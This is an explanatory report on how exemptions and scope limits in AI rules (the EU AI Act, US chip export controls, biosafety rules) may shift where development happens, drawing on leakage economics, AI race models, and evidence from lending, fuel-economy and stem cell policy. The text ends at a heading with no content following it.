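# Exemptions in AI rules and where capability development moves

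## What an exemption is, and what would show that development moved

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely bind everyone who builds it. Until November 2026, for instance, United States law kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best AI chips but let them rent the same chips abroad. According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), Alibaba and ByteDance were renting chips to train their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where Chinese companies typically leased capacity legally from non-Chinese owners.

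An exemption probably does sometimes cause development to move to where the exemption applies. At other times the work would have gone on in the same place anyway, and the exemption only determines who has to apply for a licence. The two situations look much alike from outside but call for different remedies.

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. In internal deployment, a developer uses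 its own model inside the company, before or without a public release.

### The rules in question

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages that now run to August 2028. It sets duties for those who supply or use AI systems in the EU, with separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models. Many of these duties begin only when a supplier puts a product into service or places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time.

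US export controls require a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship certain goods to certain destinations. BIS extended these controls to advanced AI chips in October 2022, as it recounts in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its latest extension, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips for data centres in any location that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

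Biosafety rules govern laboratory work with hazardous organisms and genetic material. The best-known American set comes from a funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA nearly fifty years ago and proposed a replacement in its *Request for Comment* (2026). A newer US policy on screening DNA orders covers federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative says it wants Congress to extend the policy to research without federal funding.

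### What an exemption turns on

An exemption, also called a carve-out, frees an actor, a use, a stage of work or a form of release from a rule that would otherwise apply to it. The examples below come from the November 2026 chip rule and Article 2 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes marked-up text showing that the main exclusions in Article 2 survived the July 2026 amendments. The figure for size comes from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

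| What it turns on | Example | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | US-headquartered companies receiving advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Reporting requirements still apply |
| Use | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Civilian or police use brings the system back under the Act |
| Stage of work | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market | Testing in real-world conditions stays under the Act |
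| Form of release | AI systems under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with special transparency duties stay under the Act |
| Size | Data centres supplying companies from arms-embargoed countries with no more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of chip capacity | Linked data centres count together |

Some provisions base an exemption partly on how AI is used and partly on its stage of development. The AI Act, for example, also excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research.

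The criterion an exemption depends on determines what a developer would have to change to qualify. A company can describe a project as research more easily than it can become American. The defence exclusion covers anyone doing defence work, including private contractors, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity". When an exemption depends on size, developers have a reason to split their operations to stay under the limit. BIS evidently expected this when it decided to count linked data centres together.

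Renting chips involved no exemption, because US law covered shipping a chip but not using it over a network, so there was no duty to be exempted from. This is a scope limit, which leaves an activity outside a rule because of how lawmakers defined the rule's subject. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, called the rentals "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives an older example. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them similar plants that did not count as genetically modified.

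A legislature can repeal an exemption by deleting a clause, but removing a scope limit requires redefining what the rule covers, and the new definition tends to include new exemptions. In its November 2026 rule, for example, BIS extended licensing to remote access but exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users.

Illegal evasion is a separate case. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips into China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Renting out a chip in Malaysia and smuggling one to China may both end with a Chinese model trained on American hardware, but better enforcement of the old rule would address only the smuggling.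 Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct between plain compliance and evasion, which keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. These categories are not always easy to separate. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made "contestable assertions" in its new rule about the legal status of earlier rentals, so some rentals that seemed to fall outside the old rule may yet be disputed as violations.

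### Why legislators leave things out

The most familiar reason for an exemption is the cost of compliance for small actors. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. A large company can spread such a sum over many products, but a start-up may have only one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended several measures for small firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up, because a firm that outgrows the small category would otherwise face the rules for large enterprises all at once. Most of these measures only lighten the requirements, so they are partial exemptions at most.

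Recital 25 of the Act bases the research exclusions on freedom of science and support for innovation. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces them. Researchers are also expected to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the recital sets up no body to check that they do.

The EU's AI Act supposedly excludes defence and national security because the EU lacks the power to regulate them. Under the EU's founding treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of member states, and recital 24 adds that public international law suits military AI better. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, doubt that the treaties required the exclusion. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecoms companies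 that stored personal data for security purposes. The EU's Court of Justice held there that the treaty clause does not make EU law inapplicable. If they are right, legislators chose the exclusion and could narrow it.

Industrial policy is harder to document, since few legislators call it that. The AI Act's open-source exemptions come close, as the recitals mention growth opportunities for the European economy. BIS's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pairs security with promoting "the global adoption of American technology". The exclusion for US-headquartered companies fits the second aim, though BIS could fairly answer that American parent companies are also easier to police. A scope limit can also be deliberate. Tan suggests that Washington may have left cloud access alone because it preserved market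 share and bargaining power and let the government see what Chinese companies were doing.

Sometimes rule-makers exempt an activity because they judge its risk to be low. BIS exempted recommender systems, saying they "do not pose the same national security threat". Such an exemption does little harm if the judgement is right and nobody can pass off other work as exempt.

### How development can move

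Migration is a change in where development happens, who does it or how it is labelled, caused by rules treating covered and exempt development differently. It takes three forms, and each leaves different evidence.

Relocation means moving the work to another country or organisation. A Chinese company that trains its model in Malaysia because it cannot buy the chips at home has relocated that training. So has a scientist who leaves a publicly funded laboratory for a private one to escape a condition on grants. Leases, payrolls and shipping records can reveal such moves, but predictions of relocation are far more common than records of it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes a warning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The warning is a forecast from a company with an interest in light rules,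 and it would need to be backed by actual departures to count as evidence.

Relabelling changes only the legal category of the work, which stays where it is. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules, an example Yew and colleagues take from the security writer Bruce Schneier. An AI company could do something similar by classifying product development as research. Because the work doesn't move, an investigator has to compare what a team did before and after the label changed, and outsiders can seldom see that.

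Exempt actors may also grow while covered ones hold back. Suppose grantees who must have their DNA orders screened take on fewer projects, and privately funded laboratories expand to meet the same demand. Exempt laboratories then do a larger share of the work, even though no laboratory has moved or misdescribed anything and perhaps no one decided to avoid the rule. Only figures for the whole field would show this shift.

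### Three claims and their tests

In June 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill on cloud computing. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes him warning of adversaries who dodge export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". He was claiming both that a gap exists and that activity moved into it because of the rule. A third claim, that total risk rose, usually follows, and each of the three needs separate proof.

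A lawyer can often show that a gap exists by reading the law, though not always with certainty. For example, the AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, which suggests that the Act covers internal deployment, but its exclusion for work before market release suggests the opposite. Even once the reading is settled and the gap is proved, how much anyone uses it remains unknown.

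A claim that activity moved requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the exemption. In an invented example, a country licenses large training runs but exempts universities, and a year later university runs have risen from ten to thirty. Without the exemption, perhaps eighteen of the thirty would still have taken place at universities, under licence, because chips had become cheaper. Five would have taken place at licensed companies, and seven would not have taken place at all. Only the five moved because of the exemption. The seven are extra activity that it made possible, which may be what the legislature wanted. The count of thirty is consistent with this split and many others, including one in which no runs moved.

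Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the rule, so they look for substitutes. The best is a natural experiment, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing actors it binds with actors it doesn't. If covered and exempt groups followed similar trends until the rule arrived and then diverged, the rule is a plausible cause. Testimony from the people who made the decision also helps. Timing alone is weak evidence. People with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that offshore training by Chinese groups had risen steadily after a US restriction of April 2025. That fits migration well, but the same groups were also using South-East Asian data centres to serve a growing number of foreign customers.

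Evidence about the effects of exemptions is scarce because a developer exempt from a rule is often exempt from its reporting duties too. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act as of mid-2025 and relied on precedents from other fields. Because the law is so new, this lack of documentation is only weak evidence for or against avoision.

Estimating total risk requires knowing how dangerous the work is in each channel and how much of the activity driven out of the covered channel reappears in an exempt one (the leakage rate). Of the thirty university runs, the five that moved lost the supervision a licence would have brought, and the seven extra runs added whatever danger they carry. The eighteen that never moved also went ahead unlicensed. An exemption can therefore leave risk higher than it need be even if no development moves. A critic who proves only the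 gap may still have a good case, but it is a different case from one about displaced development.

How much risk an exemption adds depends on what the licence would have achieved and on what other rules govern the exempt channel. Dutch intelligence services fall outside the AI Act when they work on national security, but Constantino and van der Linden describe a national statute that holds the services to standards of data quality and human involvement arguably close to the Act's own. They doubt that every member state has comparable safeguards. An exemption from one rule may therefore leave a project under another regime or under none.

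## What economic models predict when a rule binds only some

Environmental economists have long worried about partial rules, because a carbon price that covers some producers may just shift production to the others. They measure the shift with the leakage rate:

leakage rate = activity the rule adds at exempt actors ÷ activity the rule removes from covered actors

Both parts of the fraction count only changes that the rule causes.

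Suppose covered developers carry out 100 units of activity, each with a risk of 1. A new rule drives out 30 units and cuts the risk of the remaining 70 by a fifth, which brings covered developers' total risk down to 56. Exempt actors take up 12 of the 30 units, a leakage rate of 40%, and the other 18 stop. If each of the 12 carries a risk of k, total risk is 56 + 12k. The rule raises total risk only if k exceeds about 3.7.

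| Change to the example | Total risk | The rule backfires if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 + 12k | 3.7 |
| Exempt actors take up 6 units (leakage 20%) | 56 + 6k | 7.3 |
| Exempt actors take up all 30 units (leakage 100%) | 56 + 30k | 1.5 |
| The remaining covered work gets no safer | 70 + 12k | 2.5 |
| The remaining covered work gets two-fifths safer | 42 + 12k | 4.8 |
| The rule drives out 10 units, leakage still 40% | 72 + 4k | 7.0 |
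| The rule drives out 50 units, leakage still 40% | 40 + 20k | 3.0 |

Over these ranges, the leakage rate matters most. If a rule drives out a share d of the activity, cuts the risk of the rest by a share s and has a leakage rate L, it backfires when k is greater than (1/L) × (1 + s(1 − d)/d). Halving L therefore doubles this threshold for any d and s.

The case against the exemption requires a much smaller k than the case against the rule. If the 12 units would have stayed under the rule without the exemption, at a risk of 0.8 each, total risk would have been 65.6. The exemption therefore does harm whenever k exceeds 0.8. At k = 1, the rule still cuts total risk from 100 to 68, but that is slightly more than the 65.6 without the exemption.

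### What raises and lowers leakage

Leakage tends to be high when inputs are mobile. Companies can train models on rented chips in another country, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done. Leakage also tends to be high when customers can easily replace a covered model with an exempt one, which gives exempt suppliers room to grow. High compliance costs make more of the work worth moving.

Exempt actors can take up displaced work only if they can get chips and staff, both of which are scarce for frontier AI development. Some customers, perhaps hospitals or banks, may insist on a supplier that follows the rules. A developer that wants to sell in the regulated market may also have to comply wherever it operates.

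Leakage also depends on the number of exempt rivals. In the textbook Cournot model, a few firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to make, knowing that more output lowers the price. If demand is a straight line, unit costs are constant and every firm has spare capacity, a cost that falls only on covered firms produces a leakage rate of e/(e + 1), where e is the number of exempt firms. One exempt rival replaces half of the output that covered firms cut, and nine replace 90%. By this logic, an exemption for one named company should leak less than an exemption for a whole class, provided the company can't expand without limit.

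*Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives simple formulae for leakage in a sector where a rule covers only some firms. Its illustrative estimate for steel under the EU's emissions trading scheme is 25–30% or much higher, with a caveat for improvements in environmental efficiency. At 25–30%, and with no such improvement at covered plants, exempt plants would have to emit 3.3 to 4 times as much per tonne of steel as covered plants before the scheme raised total emissions.

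The best-known simulation is in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie 2009), which models a partly regulated, imperfectly competitive industry and applies the model to a market-based limit on carbon dioxide from California's power sector. In the simulation, a rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about one-third of the emissions reductions of a complete rule, at more than twice the cost per ton. The partial rule's total cost was therefore at least roughly two-thirds that of the complete rule.

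Emissions still fell despite the leakage. The missing two-thirds includes both production that shifted to exempt plants and cuts that exempt plants never had to make, so it is not a leakage rate. Leakage also happens easily in electricity, because a kilowatt-hour does the same job whoever generates it. AI models differ in quality, so an exempt one may be a poor replacement.

### Who moves first

The calculations so far assume that displaced work carries average risk, but the actors with the most to hide may leave first. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units carry a risk of 0.5 each and the other 10 carry a risk of 5.5 each, for a total of 100 as before. The rule drives out all 10 high-risk units and 20 low-risk ones, and exempt actors take up the 10 high-risk units and 2 of the low-risk ones. Average risk per unit is then about 4.7 in the exempt channel and 0.4 in the covered one.

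Total risk has dropped to 84, even though 4.7 is well above the threshold of 3.7, because the risky projects were just as risky before they moved. Sorting alone cannot make a rule backfire, but it means a smaller increase in danger is enough to do so. The rule now backfires if the move makes each project about 1.3 times as dangerous as it was, for instance through weaker security or the loss of outside inspection. Finding that exempt developers are more dangerous than covered ones therefore does not by itself show that the exemption made anyone more dangerous.

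The selection argument holds only if complying costs risky developers more than safe ones. That is plausible for a rule that requires safety tests, since risky developers would have more to fix. It is doubtful for a rule that mostly requires paperwork, because a fixed cost is a larger burden for small firms, which may be harmless. Leaving must also be no harder for risky developers than for safe ones. At the frontier it could well be harder, because the largest training runs need the most chips. Developers would also have to know how risky their own work is, which is difficult in AI. Measured shifts in lending and research are a better guide to who leaves than this reasoning.

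### When a rule slows one racer

Adding up separate units of risk works better for laboratory accidents than for a race, where one developer's speed changes what the others do. No formal model of an AI race seems to include legal exemptions for some players, but several come close.

The newest paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan sets the numbers so that racing labs spend 50% on this research and face a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule holding every lab to the share that is jointly best for them would cut the probability to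 6%. If only one lab slows to that share, its two rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. One lab's restraint thus achieves 27% of what the common rule achieves.

Gan describes restraint by one lab, but the same numbers can represent a rule that binds one lab and exempts two. Leakage is then negative. The exempt labs do less research than before because their improved odds of winning give them more to lose in a catastrophe. This result depends on the size of the prize. When one of three labs holds back slightly, its rivals speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what a surviving lab is worth without it. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold. With four labs, the threshold is eight times.

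Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own work. The probability would have fallen to about 61% by Gan's formula even if the rivals had carried on at 50%. The figure of 27% also understates the effect of partial coverage, because probabilities bunch together near the top of the scale. In cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period), one lab's restraint achieves about two-fifths of the common rule's reduction. All these numbers are illustrative. The model also omits the kind of movement an exemption is most likely to encourage, because Gan's labs can't hire one another's engineers or take over one another's chips.

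A rule can also bind every lab but cover only part of each lab's work. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that all three labs devote to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

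Exemptions for small firms might add risk in a different way if they helped another competitor reach the frontier. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Neither result is of much use for judging the risk from an exempt start-up that never gets near the frontier.

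*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. The firms can stay at the threshold if each expects the other to race after any breach, but that threat is weaker when internal models stay hidden until deployment. If the threshold rises at half the top speed of development and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race however soon a breach would be seen. When it is moderate, restraint lasts only if breaches are seen soon enough, and when it is high, restraint can last however long they stay hidden.

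That model does not include an exemption for internal deployment, but an exemption that removed reporting duties would presumably keep AI models hidden for longer. Firms that never meant to use the exemption could then abandon restraint, an effect that a leakage rate would not measure.

The economic model closest to a rule with an exemption is in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). One company builds a general-purpose model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share revenue that grows with the product's safety. A minimum safety standard applies only to the adapter. In the simplest version, with revenue split evenly and no standard, the builder raises safety to 0.25 and the adapter raises it further to 0.5. If the standard is 0.49, the builder stops spending on safety because the adapter must make up the difference to comply.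 The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without the rule. The builder's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the adapter's falls almost to zero.

The formulas for this version imply that any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter, while a standard of 0.5 or more cannot lower it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. Setting standards for both companies can work much better. Standards of 0.5 for the builder and 1 for the adapter would double the product's safety and leave both companies better off than with no rule. When safety falls in this model, it is because the exempt company gives up safety work that it used to do for its own benefit, not because anything relocates.

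Covering only some developers can also be good design. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes a race in which only developers who have made a voluntary commitment can be sanctioned for unsafe conduct. In this model, the sanctions significantly reduce unsafe behaviour where it does harm, without over-regulating useful innovation as sanctions on everyone can. A government relying on this approach would still need reckless developers to make the commitment.

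Exemptions look far worse in an older race model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) attributes to Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the risk of disaster depends only on how careful the winner is, and cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning. A rule that binds nine firms out of ten might achieve nothing if the tenth wins, even with a leakage rate of zero.

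### The pull of a large market

Most of this work leaves out relocation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models AI creators, users and regulators, lists this as a limitation, along with leaving out competition between regulatory blocs. A developer gains little by moving abroad if the rule still applies to its product. The EU's AI Act, for example, also covers suppliers outside the EU. Yew and colleagues note that some observers see this as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the Act by relocating themselves or their models.

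The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the wider pattern the Brussels effect, and Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung have applied the idea to AI. In this theory, a developer first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it earns a profit of 25 there before compliance costs, and complying costs 10, it will stay and comply. It would leave only if the cost rose above 25. It then decides whether to build a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. If that would save 3 in compliance costs but cost 4 to maintain, the developer sells the compliant version everywhere, and the rule improves products that it does not legally cover.

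*Mutually Assured Deregulation* asserts that investment flows toward regulated markets. It also cites a review of environmental rules by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is better evidence than the investment pattern, because large, rich markets are often the ones that regulate, and investors may be drawn by the customers rather than the rules.

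Making market access conditional on compliance mainly deters relocation. It does little to prevent relabelling or to constrain exempt actors inside the market, who can sell there without complying. It also doesn't affect work that never goes on sale, such as military systems or a model that a company keeps for its own use. The strength of this deterrent depends on what a developer hopes to earn, whatever companies say when they threaten to leave. A firm that expects to win a race like the one in Gan's model might consider a late European launch a minor loss.

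## Measured shifts in finance, car design and stem cell research

There is almost no data from before and after an AI rule that bound some developers and exempted others. Such data does exist for lending and stem cell research, and researchers have used it to estimate how much activity moved. Car-making offers a well-documented case of relabelling, but the numbers are much weaker.

### Who took over the banks' leveraged loans

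In March 2013 US bank supervisors issued guidance on leveraged loans, which go to companies already deep in debt, often to pay for a takeover. Private credit funds and other non-banks could carry on making these loans because they take no deposits and bank supervisors do not oversee them. This makes the gap a scope limit rather than an exemption.

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified it in a list of answers to common questions in November 2014. Leveraged lending then moved to non-banks. This pattern is evidence that the guidance caused the large banks to cut back. If banks had merely lost interest in such loans, less closely watched banks should have cut back too, and the large ones would have had no reason to wait twenty months.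 Non-banks may still have grown for other reasons, such as investors seeking better returns while interest rates were low.

Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks lent on laxer terms than banks, but non-banks did borrow more from banks after the guidance, "possibly to finance" their new loans. Banks may therefore have kept some of the risk indirectly. Their exposure would be smaller than before. If a fund lends $100 million, $40 million of it borrowed from a bank, the fund's own investors bear the first $60 million of losses. But the bank's supervisors would see only the loan to the fund, not the companies the fund lends to. The link between the borrowing and the new loans is an inference, because a non-bank can spend borrowed money on anything.

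Two of the supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), withdrew the guidance in December 2025. In a joint statement, they blamed it for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC, 2025). Kim and colleagues' findings support their claim that this lending moved. The agencies did not claim that total risk had risen, but they told banks to count "indirect exposures" when setting their own limits on leveraged lending.

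The shift of lending from banks to private funds can be used to argue either for loosening the rule for banks or for extending it to non-banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the trillion-dollar private credit market a sign that banks carry too heavy a burden, according to Banking Dive, while the former FDIC chair Martin Gruenberg noted that some of these lenders are highly leveraged and have deep connections to banks. The withdrawal of the guidance may help test whether it caused the shift. If it did, some of the lending should now return to banks, though private funds have had a decade to build up money and customers of their own.

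### Mortgages, where technology was changing too

Between 2007 and 2015, the non-bank share of new US home loans rose from roughly 30% to 50%. Regulators tightened the rules for banks in those years, while online lenders made it easier to borrow. Either change could explain the rise. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017, revised 2018) by comparing counties according to how hard four new burdens had hit the banks that lent there.

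The table gives the estimated effect from 2008 to 2015 of raising each burden by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average county and one well above average.

| Burden on a county's banks | Gain in non-banks' share of lending (percentage points) | Growth in non-bank lending (% of all the county's lending in 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Building up capital | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Reliance on mortgage servicing rights | 1.9 | 1.9 |
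| Lawsuits over mortgages from the financial crisis | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Closure of a lax supervisor | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| *Average change across counties, for comparison* | *about 20* | *27* |

New rules made it more expensive for banks to hold servicing rights, which are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. In 2011, stricter agencies took over the supervision of lenders from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had been lax.

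Non-banks' share can rise merely because banks lend less, which is why the table includes the last column. Non-banks also lent more in the burdened counties, so they were taking on new business. Buchak and colleagues say non-banks filled only part of the gap, which implies a leakage rate below 100%.

The timing also fits. Non-banks' share jumped in 2013 in the counties most exposed to the servicing rule, which the Federal Reserve finalised that year, and in 2011 in those most exposed to the OTS closure. Some banks, however, may have built up capital because few people nearby wanted mortgages, in which case weak lending would explain the capital rather than the reverse. To address this, Buchak and colleagues used banks' capital losses from 2006 to 2008 to predict which banks would have to rebuild later, and the result held. The check is imperfect because banks probably lost most where housing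 markets fell hardest.

To separate the causes of the national growth, the paper models banks, conventional non-banks and online lenders competing for borrowers. In the model, tighter regulation alone gave non-banks about 12 percentage points of their roughly 20-point gain in market share, and better online lending technology alone gave them about 6. The paper therefore attributes about 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology, and leaves about 10% unexplained.

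This split is less certain than the county results, because the model contains no direct measure of regulation. Buchak and colleagues infer the burden from the market share that banks lost to conventional non-banks, after allowing for interest rates and assuming that the difference in service between the two stayed constant. Anything else that hurt banks is counted as regulation. That could include the fall in interest rates, since cheap deposits give banks less of an advantage when everyone can borrow cheaply. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports the split from a May 2017 draft, which was up to 55% for regulation and 35% for technology. Regulation was the larger cause in both versions.

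Conventional non-banks charged interest rates only about 0.03 percentage points lower than banks did for similar loans, so price had little to do with the shift. In the model, regulation works mostly by stopping banks from making some loans.

Among conforming loans, the kind that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, non-banks' borrowers were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely than banks' borrowers to fall at least 60 days behind within two years. A credit score three points lower would have had the same effect. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set conditions for the loans they buy from banks and non-banks alike, so even lenders outside banking regulation had to meet their standards. Buchak and colleagues warn against calling the shift harmful. Non-banks don't fund themselves with insured deposits, which may make the banking system safer, but they depend heavily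 on other government guarantees.

The study also partly supports the idea that the riskiest activity leaves first. Non-banks' share of federally insured loans for less creditworthy borrowers grew from about 45% to 75%, and non-banks did more of their business with poorer and minority borrowers. Among conforming loans, though, a credit score 100 points higher made a borrower only 2 percentage points less likely to use a non-bank. Banks may have been avoiding lawsuits more than defaults, since several suits and enforcement actions concerned their treatment of these groups.

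Before the financial crisis, Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, escaped a strict supervisor by switching from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It stayed in the same business and remained regulated, changing only the category it came under. The OTS advertised its laxity to attract lenders and the funds they brought, which critics called a "competition in laxity".

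### The car that counted as a truck

Chrysler did something similar with the PT Cruiser, a small family car that counted as a light truck under US fuel-economy rules. The rules set a looser standard for a manufacturer's light trucks, a category that includes sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and minivans, than for its cars. When the PT Cruiser came out in 2000, CBS News gave the standards as 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and 20.7 for light trucks.

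The PT Cruiser had a flat cargo area and seats that folded out of the way (Maynard, 2000, *Chrysler plans to get some mileage out of its PT Cruiser*). These features satisfied the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fuel-economy programme. The Environmental Protection Agency still held the vehicle to the emissions standards for passenger cars, so the relabelling helped under the fuel-economy rule but not the emissions rule.

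Counting the PT Cruiser as a truck also helped Chrysler with its other trucks, because the standard applies to the average of everything a company sells in a category. For example, a company that sells 800,000 trucks averaging 20 miles per gallon misses the 20.7 standard. If it also sells 200,000 small vehicles that get 25 and count as trucks, its truck average rises to about 20.8 and it complies without improving a single pickup. If those 200,000 counted as cars, they would lower its car average instead. WardsAuto's *CAFE Changes Stir Debate* reports that Chrysler used the PT Cruiser's better mileage to raise its truck average.

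It is harder to say how much the looser standard contributed to the wider boom in light trucks. Environmental groups have long complained that manufacturers add truck-like features to qualify for it, according to Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003). But many Americans wanted tall, roomy vehicles and could afford the petrol. Even the folding seats are ambiguous evidence, since they are also useful for carrying large items such as bicycles.

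A later rule change suggests a way to separate the effect of the standard from that of buyers' tastes. According to the Department of Energy, two-wheel-drive SUVs of up to 6,000 pounds have counted as cars since model year 2011, while four-wheel-drive versions of the same models still count as trucks. If manufacturers dropped the two-wheel-drive versions faster than before 2011, the rule would be the more likely reason, because a growing taste for SUVs should raise sales of both versions. Without an estimate of this kind, the PT Cruiser is good evidence that manufacturers relabel vehicles, but not of how many trucks the rule put on the road.

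Regulators knew about the problem years before they fixed it. NHTSA recounts that a clause in an annual funding law restricted its authority until December 2001. By the end of 2003, according to Work Truck's *Rules Regulating Gas Mileage Face an Overhaul* (2003), the agency wanted to stop classifying the PT Cruiser as a truck and to address a gap that let the much larger Hummer H2 escape fuel-economy limits. The eventual rule disqualified the PT Cruiser, but only after a delay of about five years. It also gave some light trucks a target of 28.4 miles per gallon, above the car standard of the time. With a higher target for trucks, carmakers gain less from having a vehicle classified as one, so regulators have less need to police the classification.

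### Stem cell research after August 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private, state or foreign money. Furman, Murray and Stern pointed out in an early draft of *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy also allowed the first federal funding for such research, so even scientists who relied on federal money did not face a complete ban.

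In the published version, *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimate what American scientists would have produced without the limit. They counted later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited the field's core papers from before the policy. For comparison, they did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and that the policy did not directly affect.

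American stem cell research fell 35–40% short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States caught up from 2004 to 2007. Researchers at elite American universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude from interviews with scientists that elite institutions found other money, and that working with colleagues in less restrictive countries was another way to stay in the field.

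The law left every laboratory free to use other money, but doing so was expensive. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that privately funded work required a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, a well-known stem cell researcher at the Salk Institute, told the magazine, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." California responded with $3 billion of state money, according to Science 2.0's *The Academic Biomedical Workforce Is Aging And It Will Affect Academic Funding*.

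The measured shortfall may overstate the real one, because Furman and colleagues compare American output with foreign output. If foreign laboratories produced 10% more because American ones held back, a measured shortfall of 40% would mean a real one of 34%. RNA interference is also an imperfect comparison. Its discoverers won a Nobel Prize in 2006, and an unusually strong run for American work in that field would make stem cell research look worse by comparison. Furman and colleagues also acknowledge that citations are a rough measure.

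The recovery also cannot be used as a leakage rate, because some of it may have been federally funded work on the permitted lines, which the rules still covered. The study provides no evidence about whether exempt research was more dangerous, since the objection to that research was moral and concerned the destruction of embryos. Biosafety rules tied to public funding have a similar structure but address physical danger.

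### How well the findings transfer to AI

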